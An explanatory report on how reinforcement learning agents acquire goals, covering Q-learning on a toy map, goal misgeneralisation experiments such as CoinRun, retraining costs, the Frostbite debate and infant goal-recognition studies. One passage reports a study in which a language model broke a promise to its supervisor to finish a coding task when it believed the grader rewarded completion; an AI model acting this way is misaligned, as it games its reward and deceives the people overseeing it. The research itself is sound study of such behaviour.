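# Why reinforcement learning agents learn one goal and not others, and what this means for cooperation

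## Reward, policy and goal

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program or robot that makes decisions, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time, without being given examples of the right action. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) lists RL programs that have mastered chess and go, beaten expert players at poker and controlled nuclear fusion reactors. Developers of large language models also use RL as one of several training stages.

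In the games and the reactor, somebody fixed the task in advance and wrote down a measure of success. A helper, by contrast, has to work out what another person wants and then help bring it about, and what the person wants may change from one hour to the next. Whether an agent can learn to do this from a fixed reward depends on what RL training leaves in the agent, and on how we define the agent's "goal".

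### States, actions and returns

RL researchers describe a task in terms of states and actions. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. If the chances of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and action, the task is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting of the field. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a state that ends the task.

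A map of five places can illustrate all of this. Two-way paths join S to N, S to M, N to A, M to A, and N to B.

| Place | Paths lead to |
|---|---|
| S | N, M |
| N | S, A, B |
| M | S, A |
| A | N, M |
| B | N |

The state is the place where the agent stands, and an action is a step along one path. One place is the goal. Entering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. If the goal is A, one complete policy goes from S to M, from M to A, from N to A, and from B to N. A policy that goes from S to N instead is equally good, because both routes to A take two steps. B has only one two-step route from S, through N.

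The agent's task is to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using it. It keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours agents that reach their goal quickly. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it is 15 steps ahead, and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The discount factor can also be read as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step.

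On the map the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that takes the path S–M–A collects 0 and then 1, so its return is 0.9. An agent that takes S–N–B–N–A collects the 1 on its fourth step, so its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Many RL methods work by estimating action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. An agent that knows the action values of the best policy has no need to think ahead, since it can simply take the action with the highest value wherever it stands. Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step:

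Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, and "max" is the highest action value available there. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one that includes the reward just received. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap to close. Over repeated episodes, the value of the final step into the goal therefore spreads backwards along the route. On this map, it spreads from the step M–A to the step S–M. The agent has to explore to avoid settling too early on a mediocre route. A common rule is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action occasionally.

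### Learning with and without a model

Q-learning is model-free, meaning it does not learn to predict which state follows an action. A Q-learning agent at S has one number for each of the two paths, but neither number records where its path leads. Other model-free methods adjust the policy directly, or learn both a policy and a value estimate.

A model-based agent estimates the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and often the reward as well. It can then compare routes by calculation before it moves, which RL researchers call planning. The usual reason to learn a model is to reduce the experience the agent needs. Jeen notes that RL agents typically need billions of interactions to solve hard problems, the equivalent of many human lifetimes, and practice inside a learned model can replace some of them. However, errors in the model can lead the agent to choose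 bad actions. A model is also useful for cooperation, because the prediction that a path leads from N to B stays true whichever place is the goal.

The distinction between the two families is less sharp inside a large neural network. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, describes model-free training as learning heuristics about which actions bring reward in which states, but does not take such training to rule out planning. "Model-free" describes the training method, and the trained network may still contain something that works like a model.

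### How a reward function expresses a goal

The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards, and in Jeen's formulation it defines the task. The simplest way to express a goal, and the one the map uses, is to give a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. Changing the goal from A to B then means moving the 1 to B without changing any of the paths.

Some goals are harder to express in this form. Murphy gives the example of an instruction in the video game Minecraft to shear a sheep for its wool. Because a single moment of the game may not show whether the player has done this, one research team trained a separate model to score a series of recent video frames against the written instruction.

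The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude some goals. A reward function cannot express a goal that contains incomparable outcomes, where neither is better and they are not equally good, or incommensurable outcomes, which share no common scale. For example, someone torn between a career abroad and an ageing parent at home may have no common scale for weighing the two, but an assistant that works from a single reward number has to assume one.

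### Two meanings of "the agent's goal"

Even when the reward function is exactly right, the phrase "the agent's goal" is ambiguous. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) says the word "goal" "lives a conflicted life" in RL. Traditionally, it refers to maximising the return, so the agent's goal is whatever its designers chose to reward. But it can also mean what a trained agent pursues in new surroundings, judging by its behaviour, and that may differ from what the designers rewarded.

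In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random positions, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward had not favoured either goal. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal that matched the intended one during training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

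*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an experiment that bears more directly on cooperation. An agent earned reward by visiting a set of spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that too and accumulated a large negative reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. It could usually have avoided negative reward by standing still. The agent had learned to copy its companion, which resembles cooperation as long as the companion is right.

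An agent can still have consistent preferences in situations it was not trained on. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them on two such objects in succession. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, for 276 pairs. The training had not constrained these choices. For each agent they fitted one score per object, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents trained in two stages also kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second goal lacked. The study used toy mazes, one training algorithm and one training run per agent, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

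No one could have predicted from the reward alone which features would matter. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to influence agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced it more than shape. Both teams used the same training algorithm on images of mazes.

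Behaviour may also come to depend on the reward process itself. A model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all. According to *Misalignment or misuse?*, this is normal in model-free training, where the reward updates the policy without becoming the system's goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found evidence that long training can change this. They took saved versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from an RL run without safety training, and further trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some documents described a grader (the automated process that scores the model's answers) that rewards finishing the task, and others described one that rewards honesty. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. What the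 model had learned about the grader affected this choice much more in a version from late in the run than in an earlier one. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader favoured completion and 9% when they said it favoured honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for the earlier version.

To avoid confusion, this report uses two terms. The trained reward is the reward function used in training, and the pursued goal is whatever the agent's behaviour brings about when circumstances change.

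### The argument that such agents make poor partners

The case against trial-and-error learning as a basis for cooperation has four premises.

1. Training on one reward yields behaviour fit for that reward only.
2. A partner's goals vary and often go unstated.
3. A good partner must therefore recognise a goal and be able to pursue it.
4. Trial and error on a fixed reward supplies neither ability.

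The conclusion is that an agent with no other training is a poor partner.

The CoinRun result complicates the opening premise because, once the coin moved, the agent's behaviour no longer served even the reward it was trained on. Brown and Young's agents complicate it in the opposite way, because their preferences extended to objects that had never earned them a reward. But those objects resembled the training objects, and a partner's wishes may not resemble anything the agent has met. A better premise to test is that skill at earning one reward does not reliably give an agent skill at earning another.

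Partners' goals vary in more than one way. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), trained agents met partners whose goals overlapped with their own fully, partly or not at all. In one test environment, a simple game of reaching goal tiles, all the agents sometimes futilely pursued joint goals when the partner shared none of them, and they cooperated too little when the goals did overlap. An agent therefore has to judge whether it and its partner have a common goal, as well as which goal that is.

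A partner that must recognise a goal and be able to pursue it needs two abilities, and an agent can have either one without the other. Goal recognition means working out what another agent is trying to achieve from what it does or says. Goal flexibility means using what one learned for earlier goals to pursue a newly given one. Suppose a partner on the map sets out from S and steps to N. It may be heading for A or for B, so an observer has to wait for the next step or find some other clue. If the partner steps to M instead, A is the better guess, because going to B that way would be a detour. An agent could make these inferences perfectly and still know only how to walk to A, while another could know the way to both places and not know which one its partner wants.

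Researchers have built systems with one ability and not the other. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a neural network that learns to model other agents from limited observation, but its task does not include helping them. A goal-conditioned policy receives the goal as an input along with the state, so it can pursue many goals, but someone has to specify which one.

An agent may learn something about its partner without using it to cooperate. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) included a cooperative game in which two players each had a hidden goal colour and gained by collecting coins that served either player's goal. Agents using two of the comparison methods learned to predict the other player's actions with about 50% accuracy, but never learned to distinguish the coins their partner needed from coins that helped neither player. In *Do deep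 reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), agents learned to spread out over a set of landmarks, and researchers could tell from an agent's internal activity which landmark each of the others would end up covering. But the same agents coped poorly with unfamiliar partners that always headed for one fixed spot.

The remaining premise, that trial and error supplies neither recognition nor flexibility, depends on the reward being fixed. A designer can instead vary the reward from episode to episode, give the policy the goal as an input, or reward an agent for meeting a goal that only its partner knows. In each case the agent still learns by trial and error. If these methods produce recognition or flexibility, the argument applies only to training on a single unchanging reward and does not establish whether RL in general is unsuited to cooperation.

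## Why behaviour learned for one reward does not carry over to another

By the time an agent has learned to reach point A on a map, it has usually walked every path, including the one into point B. If the designer then moves the reward to B, the agent still has to learn the way there, because Q-learning does not record where the paths lead.

### What the action values record

After every step, Q-learning moves one estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the reward appears only as r. On the map, only the step into the goal earns a reward, so all the other values derive from that step. Suppose the goal is A, all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.5. The first time the agent steps from M to A, r is 1, and the estimate for M–A moves halfway there, to 0.5. The next time it steps from S to M, r is 0, but the best value available at M is now 0.5, so the estimate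 for S–M moves halfway to 0.9 × 0.5, reaching 0.225. After many episodes, M–A settles at 1 and S–M at 0.9.

If the reward is at B instead, the same procedure on the same paths produces different numbers:

| Step | Value when the goal is A | Value when the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| S to N | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S to M | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| N to A | 1 | 0.81 |
| N to B | 0.81 | 1 |
| N to S | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| M to A | 1 | 0.81 |
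| M to S | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A to N | none | 0.9 |
| A to M | none | 0.729 |
| B to N | 0.9 | none |

At S, an agent trained for A values both paths at 0.9, because each leads to A in two steps. For B, the path through M is worth only 0.729, because it takes four steps instead of two. At N, the step to A has the highest A value. Moving to B and moving back to S both have an A value of 0.81, because either move adds two steps to the journey to A. The A column therefore doesn't distinguish these two moves, even though B is right next to N. Each value records the discounted reward ahead but not the places on the way. The column also has no values for leaving A, because every episode ended there.

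An agent that had stored where each path leads could calculate the B column without taking a step.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, depend on the reward in the same way. The algorithm lets the agent act, measures the return G that follows each action, and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to G × ∇ log π(a | s). The gradient gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and G, which is calculated from the reward, scales that change. Actions followed by a high return therefore become more likely at the expense of the others. An agent trained for A almost always steps from N to A. The steps to B and S both become rare, and one cannot tell from their probabilities which of them leads to B. When the reward moves, training has to reverse the changes that made the step from N to A likely.

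Skill at one reward therefore does not reliably give skill at another, whether the agent learns action values or a policy. Either carries over only as far as the best routes for the two rewards overlap, as they do for the step from S to N. A large neural network might also learn where actions lead as a by-product, but neither training rule requires it to.

### What an agent can reuse, and what retraining costs

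A stored transition records a state, an action and the state that followed, and this record stays accurate when the reward changes. If the designer can calculate the new reward for each stored transition, Q-learning can learn the new goal from the old data, a technique called relabelling. However, the data must include the transitions needed for the new goal, and an agent that has always stopped at A has no record of leaving it.

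An agent that plays from images also learns to pick out objects on the screen, and a new task may need the same visual features. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes two early attempts to reuse such features in Atari games. One shared visual features between networks trained on different games, and the other trained a single network on several games. Both brought "modest benefits" in learning new games.

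The designer can also keep the whole network and continue training it on the new reward, which is called fine-tuning. This works quickly on the map. Suppose the agent trained for A starts at N after the reward has moved to B. It first steps to A, because its estimate of that step's value is still 1. It receives no reward, so the estimate drops to 0.5. The next time it is at N, the steps to B and S are tied at 0.81, and it soon tries B. In a larger task, the old policy can keep the agent away from the new reward for much longer.

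An agent needs less retraining when the new reward calls for more of its old skills. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent for 200 million steps on levels of the game of the same name, with the coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin and trained the agent for another 100,000 steps on a reward for reaching it. This extra training, 0.05% as long as the original, raised the share of levels in which the agent got the coin from 59.13% to 71.70%. The agent needed to run, jump and dodge monsters in both stages of training.

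*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that kept learning throughout an experiment in which it earned reward by chopping down trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, the reward function was the same, but the best behaviour was now to leave some trees standing. The agent instead cleared almost all of them and earned close to nothing for a long period before it learned to hold back. When the minimum regrowth rate was set to zero, it cut down every tree and could not recover.

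Retraining can also destroy the old skill. As the agent on the map learns to reach B, the value of N–A falls from 1 to 0.81 and the value of N–B rises to 1. The agent then no longer goes to A from N, and has to relearn this if its designer wants A again. In a neural network, the same weights produce the outputs for many states, so training on one task can also change behaviour in situations that the training never included. RL researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A designer can avoid it by keeping a separate network for every task, but this takes more storage and the agent still has to learn each new task separately.

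Forgetting may also be incomplete. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some preferences from their first goal after training on a second, so a retrained agent can keep an old bias even after losing an old skill. Retraining also takes time, and even 100,000 steps of practice is too slow for a helper if the person it is helping changes their mind during the afternoon.

### The Frostbite argument

People seem able to switch to a new goal without retraining. The best-known argument for this uses Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes before time runs out. Lake and colleagues compared human players with DQN, a deep Q-learning program that learned 49 Atari games from screen images and reached at least human level in 29 of them.

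Part of the comparison was about how quickly people and DQN learn. DQN trained on Frostbite for the equivalent of 924 hours of play and scored less than 10% of what a professional games tester scored after about two hours of practice. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play online and matched the professional's score after at most 20 minutes of practice. Later versions of DQN reached 96% of the professional's score, and RL agents have since surpassed people on all the Atari games in the standard set, but the other part of the argument does not depend on scores.

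Lake and colleagues asked readers to imagine playing Frostbite with a different aim, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little so as not to embarrass them, touching every ice floe exactly once, finishing each level at the last possible moment, or teaching a friend the game. A person who knows Frostbite can take up any of these aims immediately, whereas DQN would need retraining. Lake and colleagues concluded that people learn a model of the game, which they can use for any aim, and that DQN learns something narrower.

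This was a thought experiment, and Lake and colleagues did not test people or DQN on the new aims. The conclusion about DQN follows largely from how Q-learning works. DQN cannot in general get even the lowest score by choosing the action with the lowest value, because each value assumes that the agent will play for a high score from the next step onwards. A person who has just learned Frostbite will understand at once what finishing at the last moment involves, but may need practice to do it.

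Lake and colleagues also predicted that changing the colours or appearance of objects would badly damage DQN's performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested a range of trained agents on changes of this kind to Atari games. The aim of each game stayed the same, and most of the changes made the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was heading for the agent.

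Across about 30 such variations of 17 games, every type of agent scored lower overall than on the originals. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, remained above expert human level on average but lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games used for a comparison with people. About 130 people recruited online each played one of these 15 games and then its variation. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. The Pong agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, so they played badly when the paddle stopped moving.

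The human players had one advantage in this comparison, since they could learn during their 15 minutes on each variation and the agents could not. The study did not test new goals, but an agent whose skill depends on cues as incidental as the opponent's paddle may fail at a new task even when the task requires exactly that skill. Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images coped well with changes of colour, but most changes to the gameplay still made them perform worse.

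*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Lake and colleagues' article in 2017 with replies from other researchers. Most respondents who discussed flexibility accepted that people have it but disagreed about where it comes from. Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues pointed out in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* that DQN had learned every game from scratch, while people bring a lifetime of learning to each one. They proposed training networks on many related tasks at once. A network learning chess, for example, would also learn to predict its opponent's moves and explain positions, and anything it learned that helped with all these tasks would be more likely to help with a new one. Lake and colleagues had anticipated the point about prior experience and agreed with it, but they regarded people's use of that experience as the thing to be explained.

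Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* for a team at the AI company DeepMind. They agreed that human-like intelligence needs internal models, but wanted agents to learn these models instead of relying on engineers to build them in. They argued that researchers could write down a model of simple physics, but hardly one of human dialogue or Japanese cuisine. They noted that an agent also needs to learn how to use its model, especially when its goals change over time. They also defended model-free learning as valuable in its own right, citing its successes in games and robotics and the rapid fall in the amount of data it needed.

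Other replies dealt with where new goals would come from. Cooper (2017), in *Deep-learning networks and the functional architecture of executive control*, argued that an agent needs subsystems that generate, monitor and switch goals without human intervention. Oudeyer pointed to work on curiosity, in which agents choose their own goals. *Avoiding frostbite* (2017) stressed that agents can learn faster from other people and, with language, gain access to abstract information. In their response, *Ingredients of intelligence* (2017), Lake and colleagues wrote that the disagreement was about where their proposed ingredients come from and how they are structured.

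Researchers later built a network that can adopt one of the aims on the Frostbite list, losing on purpose. *Zero-shot task adaptation by homoiconic meta-mapping* (2019) describes a network that represents each task internally and learns "meta-mappings", which turn the representation of one task into that of another. After examples of winning and losing at poker, for instance, the network could apply the same change to blackjack and try to lose without having practised losing at it. *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks* (2020) reports that the method worked on tasks ranging from image classification to RL, including some changes of task that the network had not met in training. The results support Hansen and colleagues' view that varied training can produce flexibility. They do not weaken the case against training on a single reward, because the network had practised many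 tasks and many changes between them.

### Three failures that look alike

An agent that does not do what someone wants may lack goal flexibility. Two other common explanations are that the reward was wrong and that the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. To illustrate all three, suppose the map also has a coin that the agent can see.

| Failure | Example on the map | Score on the trained reward |
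|---|---|---|
| Missing goal flexibility | The agent learned to reach A. Someone now wants it at B, and it cannot find the way. | Still high |
| Badly specified reward | The designer wanted the agent at B but put the reward at A. | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The reward was for reaching the coin, which was always at A. The coin is now at B, and the agent goes to A. | Low |

Langosco and colleagues use the score to distinguish a badly specified reward from a misgeneralised goal. An agent with a badly specified reward scores well on the measure it was trained on, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly on it. The Atari game Kangaroo has a badly specified reward if the designer wants the player, a mother kangaroo, to rescue her child. The game also awards points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues report that trained agents put fighting ahead of the rescue.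 The designer could fix this by changing the points. Changing the reward would not have helped in CoinRun, where the reward was already correct.

An agent may also simply stop working in new surroundings. To tell this apart from goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path fits better with heading for some goal or with following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the reward is low and the goal explains the path better. They tried this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading steadily to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

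*Goal Misgeneralization* adds that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new surroundings, meaning that it could learn to do so with a little extra training. Armstrong and colleagues retrained the CoinRun agent in 100,000 steps, which suggests that it meets this condition.

### How agents learn the wrong goal from the right reward

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels in which the obstacles and enemies varied but the coin's position did not. When they moved the coin, the agent still picked it up fairly often, but mostly by accident. In Armstrong and colleagues' version of the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy of always moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the agent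 earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right. Their training algorithm also learns a separate estimate of how good each state is, and this estimate was highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. So one training run had produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the policy and reaching the wall in the value estimate.

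An agent can learn a substitute goal even when that goal matches the reward imperfectly. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, displayed in a corner of the screen.

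The agent that followed its partner through the spheres in the wrong order is the closest of these cases to cooperation. Unlike the CoinRun experiment, this one was not set up to produce the failure. The agent came from an earlier project on learning by watching others. It was rewarded only for its own visits to the spheres, not for following its partner, but it was also trained to predict where its partner was. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to copy the route and remember it.

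For the test, the researchers kept the partner present throughout. They placed five target locations in simulated worlds of 32 by 32 metres and ran 100 trials with each of three partners. One visited the targets in the right order, one moved at random, and one always went to a wrong target next. With the third partner, the agent did far worse than it would have by moving at random. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map, and its performance fell much less. The unintended goal did more damage because the agent was good at navigating and copying.

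Similar failures can arise whenever a helper learns from someone's past choices. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of an assistant that books flights for Alice. The assistant looks for weights on cost, number of stops and flying at night that explain two of her past bookings. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. Both times she chose the flight without stops, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain these choices equally well. An assistant that chooses the second set will book her expensive night flights. The assistant is only searching for weights that fit her choices, so the problem is not specific to RL.

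### Remedies for goal misgeneralisation

Remedies for goal misgeneralisation are meant to keep an agent pursuing the goal its designers intended, and do not enable it to take up a new one.

The most direct remedy is to vary during training whatever might change later. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In a simpler game, agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Those trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but those trained on 100-step episodes did not. A little variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location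 until the region was quite large.

The partner-following agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns whom to copy. But designers have to guess in advance what will vary. An assistant trained before the Covid pandemic to arrange Alice's social life might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she preferred, because its training never distinguished the two.

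A designer can have the agent consider several possible goals instead of anticipating every change. Armstrong and colleagues did this with a proprietary algorithm; two of them worked for the company Aligned AI. After normal training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward. The algorithm compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one that in effect rewarded reaching the end of the level and one that rewarded getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. When retrained on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of both rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

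The paper's full title overstates the result by describing goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun as solved. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and other researchers cannot easily examine why the algorithm works because it is proprietary. The experiment does show that very little human input can resolve an ambiguity that remained after 200 million steps of training.

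An agent can also ask for help while it is working. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, describes work by Trinh, Plaut and colleagues on agents that ask a mentor when they are uncertain. The researchers conclude that this "mostly" reduces the problem, but that their current methods have substantial weaknesses. The agent has to be uncertain at the right moments, though. If its training never separated the coin from the end of the level, it may run past the coin without becoming uncertain.

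## How people recognise a goal and help with it

Toddlers can often work out what an adult is trying to do and help with it, without instructions or a reward. Experiments on this kind of helping, and on how people and animals adapt when their own goals change, give a standard for judging RL agents, though people do not always meet it.

### Helping at 18 months

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months in 10 situations where a man they had just met was having trouble with a task. In one, he carried magazines to a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors. In another, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it. In others, he let a book slip from a stack he was building, or tried to get a spoon out of a box through a hole that was too small, apparently unaware of a flap in the side.

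An infant might open a cabinet just because opening cabinets is fun. Each situation therefore had a control version with the same objects but no sign of a problem. For example, the man threw the marker on the floor on purpose, or bumped into the cabinet doors while lifting the magazines onto the cabinet. Each infant saw five situations with a problem and the other five as controls, so 12 infants saw each version of each situation.

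In six of the 10 situations, the infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem than when he didn't. In the other four, they behaved much the same either way. Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of the helpful acts came within the first 10 seconds, before the man looked at the child or said anything. He never asked for help, and the infants got no praise or reward for helping.

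Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees, with a familiar caretaker in place of the man. All three fetched objects that the caretaker was reaching for. Out of 13 chances in each condition, Alex fetched the object 5 times, Annet 9 and Alexandra 10 when the caretaker was reaching, compared with 0, 0 and 3 times in the control condition. None of them helped reliably with closed doors, slipping books or hidden flaps, even in two extra tasks that made the problem more obvious. An outstretched arm makes the goal and the remedy easy to see, and the children also helped most when the man was reaching. Warneken and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees and children are both willing to help but differ in how well they can tell what help someone needs.

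Three animals are a very small sample, and later work was more favourable to chimpanzees. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward. In another experiment, chimpanzees helped an unrelated chimpanzee get to food by using a skill they had just learned. Using the skill for another animal's goal is a simple form of goal flexibility.

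Earlier rewards may have taught the children to help even though these tests offered none, just as a trained RL agent keeps acting after its designers stop rewarding it. Warneken and Tomasello answered a similar objection by arguing that 18-month-olds are too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help, and that many of the tasks would have been new to them. *The roots of human altruism* (2009) adds that external rewards make infants less inclined to help. This would be hard to explain if infants helped mainly to earn rewards.

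A good partner needs to recognise a goal and help with it, but children seem to learn to recognise goals before they can reliably help. At 14 months, toddlers notice which of two objects a person is reaching for, and some fetch things for adults who can't reach them. But toddlers often fail to give appropriate help until well into their second year.

### What infants expect other people to do

Infants recognise other people's goals long before they can help with them. In an experiment Amanda Woodward published in 1998, infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys, such as a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, and these infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the new toy than when it reached to a new place for the old toy. The reach to the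 old place was the more familiar movement, so the infants had apparently understood the original reach as being for the toy. Nine-month-olds showed this clearly, and infants of five and six months showed it too.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) found that infants could infer the goal of reaches they could not yet perform themselves. At least in this case, an observer does not need to have practised an action to recognise its goal.

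Infants also expect people and things with goals to take efficient routes. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, describe a 1995 experiment in which 12-month-olds repeatedly saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants were surprised if the small circle still jumped, although they had seen it make the same movement before.

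The benchmark turns experiments like these into tests that both infants and computer programs can take. Each test starts with eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, seen from above. The observer then sees two endings, one that resembles the earlier videos but makes little sense if the shape has a goal, and one that looks less familiar but fits the goal.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The first experiment tested 26 infants on two tasks, and they passed both. They looked longer when the shape went to a new object instead of its usual one, and when a shape that had always moved efficiently took a needless detour. A second experiment, with 58 infants, repeated both results, though the one for the choice of object was only just significant (p = 0.049). It also added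 four tasks, and the infants showed no reliable surprise on any of them. For instance, they did not treat a preference as belonging to one particular shape, or look longer when a shape fetched a key it no longer needed.

Earlier studies had found most of the missing abilities in infants of about this age, so the videos may have caused the failures. Stojnić and colleagues point out that the infants had never handled anything like the key. In some tasks, the walls of the grid also changed between the earlier videos and the endings, which the infants may have taken for a change of place.

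The same study tested three neural networks modelled on the one in *Machine Theory of Mind*. It trained them on thousands of videos in which shapes behaved as expected, and used their prediction error as a measure of surprise. The networks predicted that shapes that had always moved efficiently would keep doing so. But one network predicted that a shape would return to its usual place instead of its usual object, and the other two predicted neither.

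Later networks did better on parts of the benchmark. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the videos. In *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) developed IRENE, a network that represents each scene as a set of objects and the spatial relations between them. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the unexpected ending produced the larger error, where guessing would give 50%.

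| What the observer should expect | Three original networks | Hein and Diepold | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape seeks its usual object, wherever it is | 26.3 to 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| A preference belongs to one shape | 48.2 to 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| A shape switches objects only if it cannot reach its favourite | 74.0 to 81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| A shape that moves efficiently will keep doing so | 82.5 to 88.8 | 77.1 | 94.7 |
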